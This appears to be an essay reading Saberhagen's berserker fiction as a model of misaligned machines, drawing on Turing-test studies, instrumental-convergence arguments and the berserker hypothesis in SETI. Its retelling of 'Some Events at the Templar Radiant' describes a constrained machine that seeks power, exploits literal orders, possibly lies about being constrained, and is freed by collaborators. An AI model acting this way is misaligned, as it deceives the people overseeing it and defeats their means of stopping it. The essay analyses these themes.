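Liao can't tell human from berserker by conversation. He demands life histories, and his second officer pretends to be an old friend of the *Etruria*'s pilot, but the pilot replies that he doesn't remember him and guesses that it was a test. The *Etruria* sends code at the uneven speed of a human hand, but a berserker could imitate that. The *Etruria*'s pilot even tells Liao to shoot both ships down. A brave man might say this, but so might a berserker that knew its fleet would then find the colony undefended.

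Liao finds his answer on a wall of the wrecked ship that the students say they came from, where somebody has written below an improvised telescope: "Oh Be A Fine Girl Kiss Me Right Now Sweetie". He has already ordered the lifeboat destroyed when he recognises the sentence. Students use it to memorise the spectral classes of stars, which its initials list in order. One of the students had claimed that the other was teaching her about the stars at that spot. A berserker has a perfect memory and wouldn't need a memory aid, so Liao spares the lifeboat and fires on the *Etruria*.

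This isn't quite proof, because the ship had been full of students and one of them could have written the line before the attack. But finding it directly under the telescope would be quite a coincidence, and a berserker had no reason to plant it, since it couldn't have known that Liao would come aboard. The clue is good because nobody wrote it for an examiner. It is also evidence of a weakness, since people need mnemonics because they forget. The Commander similarly expects a real player to make mistakes.

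Liao would have a harder time today. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran Turing's three-player game with students and paid online participants, who chatted by text with a person and a program for five minutes and then judged which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of young person, and less than 40% of the time when it wasn't. Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, got 56%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%. Turing had forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, and they were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with those instructions. Five minutes of chat is less rigorous than the questioning French had in mind, but the language models did this well without having lived in the world as people do.

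Machines have done no better as judges. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024), Ishika Rathi and colleagues gave transcripts of earlier conversations to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to human readers. Overall, the judges did worse than chance, and both the models and the people rated the best GPT-4 witness as human more often than the actual humans. The judges could only read what somebody else had asked, whereas the berserker could choose its own moves.

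## The berserker as a model of the misaligned machine

The berserker tests Del so that it can kill him safely, and it kills because its long-dead makers ordered it to. Saberhagen's 1963 story gives this history only a few lines. Unknown empires fought a war at a time nobody can date, and Earth has inherited their machines, which still follow that "basic command."

The makers built the machine to be released in enemy territory, but their command doesn't confine it there. Del, the colonists and the people of the planet it has already destroyed had nothing to do with the war. So even in the first story, what the makers wanted differs from what they told the machine to do, although Saberhagen doesn't develop the point.

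He also never says that the berserkers killed their makers. He calls the makers "long-dead", but after so much time they would be dead anyway. The idea that the weapon turned on its own side comes from later stories, and readers who know those stories tend to read it into this one.

Saberhagen calls the machine's war on life "unconscious", but a little later he says the machine is "in some electrical way conscious" of its accumulated damage. These are consistent if the second means only that the machine registers damage, much as a car's warning light registers low oil. The descriptions on his website are less careful. *The Berserker Saga* describes the machines as "near sentient", while *The Later Tales* gives them self-aware computers more intelligent than any human. The best description is still "half genius, half idiot", from 1963.

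### Choosing by chance

Letting radioactive decay choose the tactics can make sense, because decay has no pattern for an enemy to discover. Suppose a convoy can take either of two roads and the enemy can block only one. If the commander tosses a coin to choose the road, the convoy gets through half the time, whatever the enemy does. If he follows a pattern, an enemy who discovers it can stop the convoy every time.

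But the coin is useful only because each road is sometimes the right one. If the commander finds a third road that the enemy can't reach, he should take it every time. The berserker had an option like that when Del was babbling in his chair. If chance made it hold back, its makers had included a plainly bad move among the good ones it could pick at random.

The berserker's unpredictability may have had a purpose. A berserker that always attacked helpless ships would be easy to ambush with a ship that only looked helpless, and as far as we know this one did not know that *Gizmo* was still hours away. Saberhagen doesn't suggest this explanation, though. If the machine was avoiding predictability "at almost any cost", as he puts it, doing so eventually led to its destruction.

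Newton draws his moves blindly, so they are also left to chance, and neither player is planning anything at the moment of choice. But Newton's losses change the odds of his next draw, while the berserker's atoms decay at the same rate however the last battle went. If the berserker has learned to be wary over the centuries, as Saberhagen thinks it may have, it must have learned through some other part of itself.

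### How the Builders died

In the later stories, the makers are called the Builders and their enemy the Red Race. *The Berserker Saga* dates the launch of the machines to fifty thousand years ago. In *Shiva in Steel*, Saberhagen (1998) explains that the Builders wanted an ultimate weapon to remove all life from their enemies' worlds. The berserkers did so, then destroyed the Builders too. In "Itself Surprised" (1985), Roger Zelazny's contribution to the series, humans repair a similar weapon that the Red Race had built too late. Its name seems to mean "anti-berserker berserker".

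A few Builders survived in suspended animation, and Kirkus Reviews notes that humans form an alliance with them in *Berserker Kill* (1993). The rest died either because the Builders never secured their own immunity, or because they did and an unknown malfunction changed the programming and removed it.

These are different kinds of failure, and the first story suggests a third, in which the weapon works exactly as ordered and nobody is left to stop it. The three are worth distinguishing because each needs a different remedy.

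On one reading, the Builders' order was too broad, and they should have written a narrower one. *Berserker Fury* (Saberhagen, 1997) supports this reading most directly, since it makes the destruction of all life in the Galaxy the goal of every berserker's basic programming. Skulls in the Stars likewise describes machines that followed their programming to the letter and eliminated both sides. The broad order has a practical advantage, though it seems absurdly careless. A machine told to kill everything doesn't have to recognise the Red Race, which might hide or disguise itself.

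If the Builders' order was good at first and changed later, better wording wouldn't have helped, and they needed to protect it from damage and revision. *Shiva in Steel* tentatively supports this reading. The Builders meant the weapon for enemy worlds, but its goal is "now" the end of all life everywhere, and the machines have meanwhile been finding what they consider improvements to their own programming. Saberhagen leaves the original order uncertain, though, with the phrase "whatever the precise intent of their original designers".

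The 1963 story fits the third failure best. Nobody in it suggests that the berserker's indiscriminate killing is a malfunction. The warlords wanted an indiscriminate destroyer and got one, and then they died, whatever the cause. They needed a recall signal or an expiry date. In 1977 Saberhagen described his idea as machines "that no one can turn off", which fits this failure. The remark in *Shiva in Steel* that berserkers were easier to launch than to recall also fits, so one page of that novel can be quoted in support of more than one failure. I doubt Saberhagen ever needed to choose between the failures, because the machines behave the same way in battle whichever one occurred.

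The publisher's description of Saberhagen's *Rogue Berserker* (2005) usefully distinguishes a "deviant machine" from "ordinary" berserkers. One of its definitions of a rogue is something no longer governable or accountable, which from the Builders' point of view would cover every berserker. In the series, though, an ordinary berserker is obedient, and it is dangerous because it obeys.

### What one order leads to

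Killing is a very small part of what berserkers do. They repair and improve themselves in secret automated bases, where they also build more berserkers. They learn languages from prisoners. They bargain, and Del's opponent is oddly scrupulous about it, promising only that it won't kill him "right away". They also keep human collaborators, called goodlife, as opposed to the "badlife" who resist. *G.W. Thomas on Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers*, in Black Gate, summarises the second story, "Goodlife" (1963), about a man whom a berserker has kept alive since early childhood and taught to hate human beings. The order to destroy all life covers him too, but for now he is more useful alive.

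This resembles an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. They argued that capable machines with very different final goals would tend to adopt similar means, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running, acquires resources, improves its abilities and prevents anyone from changing the goal. A machine could therefore try to survive without valuing survival for its own sake.

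The berserkers match this list closely, except for the last item. A machine that rewrites its own programming should avoid changing its final goal, because a successor with a different goal would not work toward the current one. This counts slightly against the idea that the berserkers came to kill the Builders by rewriting their own programming. Accidental damage would be a better explanation.

The match isn't evidence for the argument, because Saberhagen had a commercial reason to give the machines these abilities. Enemies that can rebuild themselves from almost nothing let a writer keep selling stories about them. In the 1977 article, he recalls that Pohl read "Stone Place" (1965) and worried that Saberhagen had wiped out the berserkers and ended the series.

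Saberhagen's "Some Events at the Templar Radiant" (1979) is the more interesting case, because a scientist named Sabel tries to switch off a berserker's order to destroy life. Sabel finds the wrecked machine in the outer tunnels of a space fortress. He wants its old video records to help him study the strange light source at the fortress's centre, so he secretly takes most of its brain to his laboratory and turns on the power. The berserker offers him information in exchange for lives to destroy. He fetches a laboratory animal, but the berserker refuses to deal for anything less than a human being.

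Sabel has been measuring the berserker's brain while they argue, and his computer finds a way around its programming. A small cylinder containing caesium-137, wired across two points in the arming mechanism, will disable the prime command for thirty years, one half-life of the isotope. Nothing marks the end of a half-life except that half the caesium has decayed, so the mechanism must somehow track the decay. Sabel had reasoned that the Builders must have had some way to approach their own machines in the laboratory. If he is right, they did have a safety catch, but somebody had to install it by hand, so it would be of little use against a berserker in flight.

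He puts the brain back in the wreck with the cylinder in place, and the machine announces that it is now "constrained". It is already trying to restart its internal power supply, and stops only when he tells it to. He orders it to copy its video records onto his recorder but gets noise. He remembers too late that he had told it what signal the recorder needed but had never ordered it to supply that signal.

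On his next visit, Sabel orders the machine to be intelligible. It shows him a beautiful woman and says she is Helen, the ancient queen his religious order venerates. It says she may still be alive in suspended animation nearby. Sabel finds her, wakes her and falls in love. Then his computer dates the light in the recording to 38 days earlier. "Helen" is a living woman working with a group of goodlife, who have been keeping him busy while they free the machine. Near the end, the red cylinder is in their leader's pocket with a stub of cut wire attached, and something is approaching through the rock.

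If the cylinder worked, the machine went on seeking power and evading instructions after its order to kill had been disabled. Saberhagen doesn't say when the collaborators cut the cylinder out, so the deception with Helen may have come later, but the attempt to restore power and the useless recording happened when it had just been installed. Perhaps those habits no longer depended on the order they were meant to serve. Or perhaps the cylinder never worked and "constrained" was a lie. Sabel admits to himself that he can't tell whether the answers are truthful, but he carries on.

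### Wiener's warning

Three years before the first berserker story, the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a warning in *Science* about machines that people can't interrupt once they have started. With such machines, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into them is the one we really want. He was thinking partly of war, where a machine trained on a war game whose rules for victory don't match a country's real interests might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

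That is very nearly what happened to the Builders, who won their war and were then killed by the machines they had built to win it. Those machines also meet Wiener's condition, though for a different reason. He worried that a machine might act too fast for anyone to intervene. The berserkers have been operating for fifty thousand years, which left plenty of time to intervene, but nobody had kept a means of stopping them.

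Wiener had in mind a machine that can do as it was told and produce a disaster because nobody thought the order through. Sabel's useless recording seems similar because an order was taken literally, but his prisoner has every reason to look for a gap in his wording. More careful wording would probably have sent it looking for another.

### A machine told to kill

The obvious objection to using the berserker as a model is that somebody told it to kill, while people who worry about AI mostly worry about harm as a by-product. In Bostrom's well-known example, an extremely capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including us. The example is alarming because the order sounds harmless. The berserker's order is plainly harmful, and the easy lesson to draw from it is not to build machines for exterminating life.

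This objection seems right as far as Del is concerned. To him the berserker is a leftover weapon, like a landmine that can travel between stars. A landmine that kills a farmer fifty years after a war is horrific, but it is still doing what it was built to do.

In the later stories, the Builders wanted to win a war, and their own deaths were a by-product of how they fought it. Their machines were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they pursued a goal that their makers didn't want pursued, at least not that far. The 1963 story doesn't say how the makers died or whether they would have minded what the machine did to Earth's colonies, so it doesn't show a machine acting against its makers' wishes.

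Defenders of the comparison can also point out that the berserker bears no malice, though emotional descriptions of it often obscure this. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the machines "life-hating", and the cover of Saberhagen's *The Berserker Wars* (1981) advertises a "Frankenstein weapon". Unlike Frankenstein's creature, who has a grievance against the man who made and abandoned him, the berserkers have no grievance against anyone. When one of them attacks a ship in *Berserker Fury* as if it were enraged, Saberhagen adds, "As if a computer could feel those emotions". In the first story, the only evil he mentions is "ancient", and he calls the dead machine's metal purged of its legacy, so the evil apparently belonged to the warlords.

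The berserker is a good model of a capable machine that can't be shamed, frightened or called back, and those features would matter just as much in the paperclip maker. But it poorly illustrates how such a machine might arise by accident. Anyone who treats it as the typical case will look for bad intentions in the people who give the orders, and may miss the harmless-sounding order that worried Bostrom.

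### Relatives in fiction

Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948) already has most of the idea. The Encyclopedia describes its Invader as a relic of a long-past interstellar war, programmed to wipe out organic life. Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) is closer to the problem of a weapon that changes. In it, small killing robots called claws fight for one side in a war with Russia. People on that side wear a device that keeps the claws away, so these makers did think of immunity. But the claws' automatic factories start designing new models that look human, and by the end the models are making weapons to use against each other. Dick's makers are still alive to see the weapon escape their control, so his story illustrates a drifting goal better than anything in "Without a Thought" does.

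Later writers mostly changed the berserkers' motive. The machines in Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987) deceive Earth before destroying it, to remove possible threats to makers who may be dead. Gregory Benford's series beginning with *In the Ocean of Night* (1977) also has hostile machine intelligences. Alastair Reynolds's Inhibitors, introduced in *Revelation Space* (2000), follow a plan so long-term that it might prove benevolent. Adrian Tchaikovsky's Architects, in *Shards of Earth* (2021), reshape planets without caring about the people there. Of these machines, the Architects come closest to causing harm as a by-product, though the Encyclopedia still lists them as descendants of the berserkers.

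### The silence of the galaxy

The name "berserker" is also used in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, asked why we see no sign of spacefaring species or their machines when they should have spread across the Galaxy by now. One explanation he considered, now known as the berserker hypothesis, is that self-replicating machines destroy civilisations soon after they discover radio. This would need to happen only once, since the machines would spread by themselves. Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021) reports that the economist Robin Hanson rejected berserkers as an explanation for the silence, based on an earlier model of probes that prey on other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, revised that model. In the original, the predators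 starve when their prey runs out, and both populations rise and fall in cycles. In the revised model, the predators can also live on raw materials. If this makes them multiply faster than they break down, they increase without limit and drive the original probes to extinction, so the Galaxy still ends up full of probes. Neither model tests Brin's version, because both cover only predators that reduce the number of other probes, not machines that kill civilisations before they can launch any. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong raised a more direct objection in 2013, that machines able to do this elsewhere would very probably have reached us already.

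In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Alex Ellery (2025) uses the name in yet another way. He treats first contact as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. If the two sides meet only once and know nothing about each other, he argues, each is driven to a "Berserker strategy" of destroying the other. These berserkers have living makers who know what they are doing. The machine that nobody can call back appears elsewhere in the paper, without the name, where he writes that a self-replicating probe's AI must be capable enough to run the probe but limited in its wider ability to do harm.
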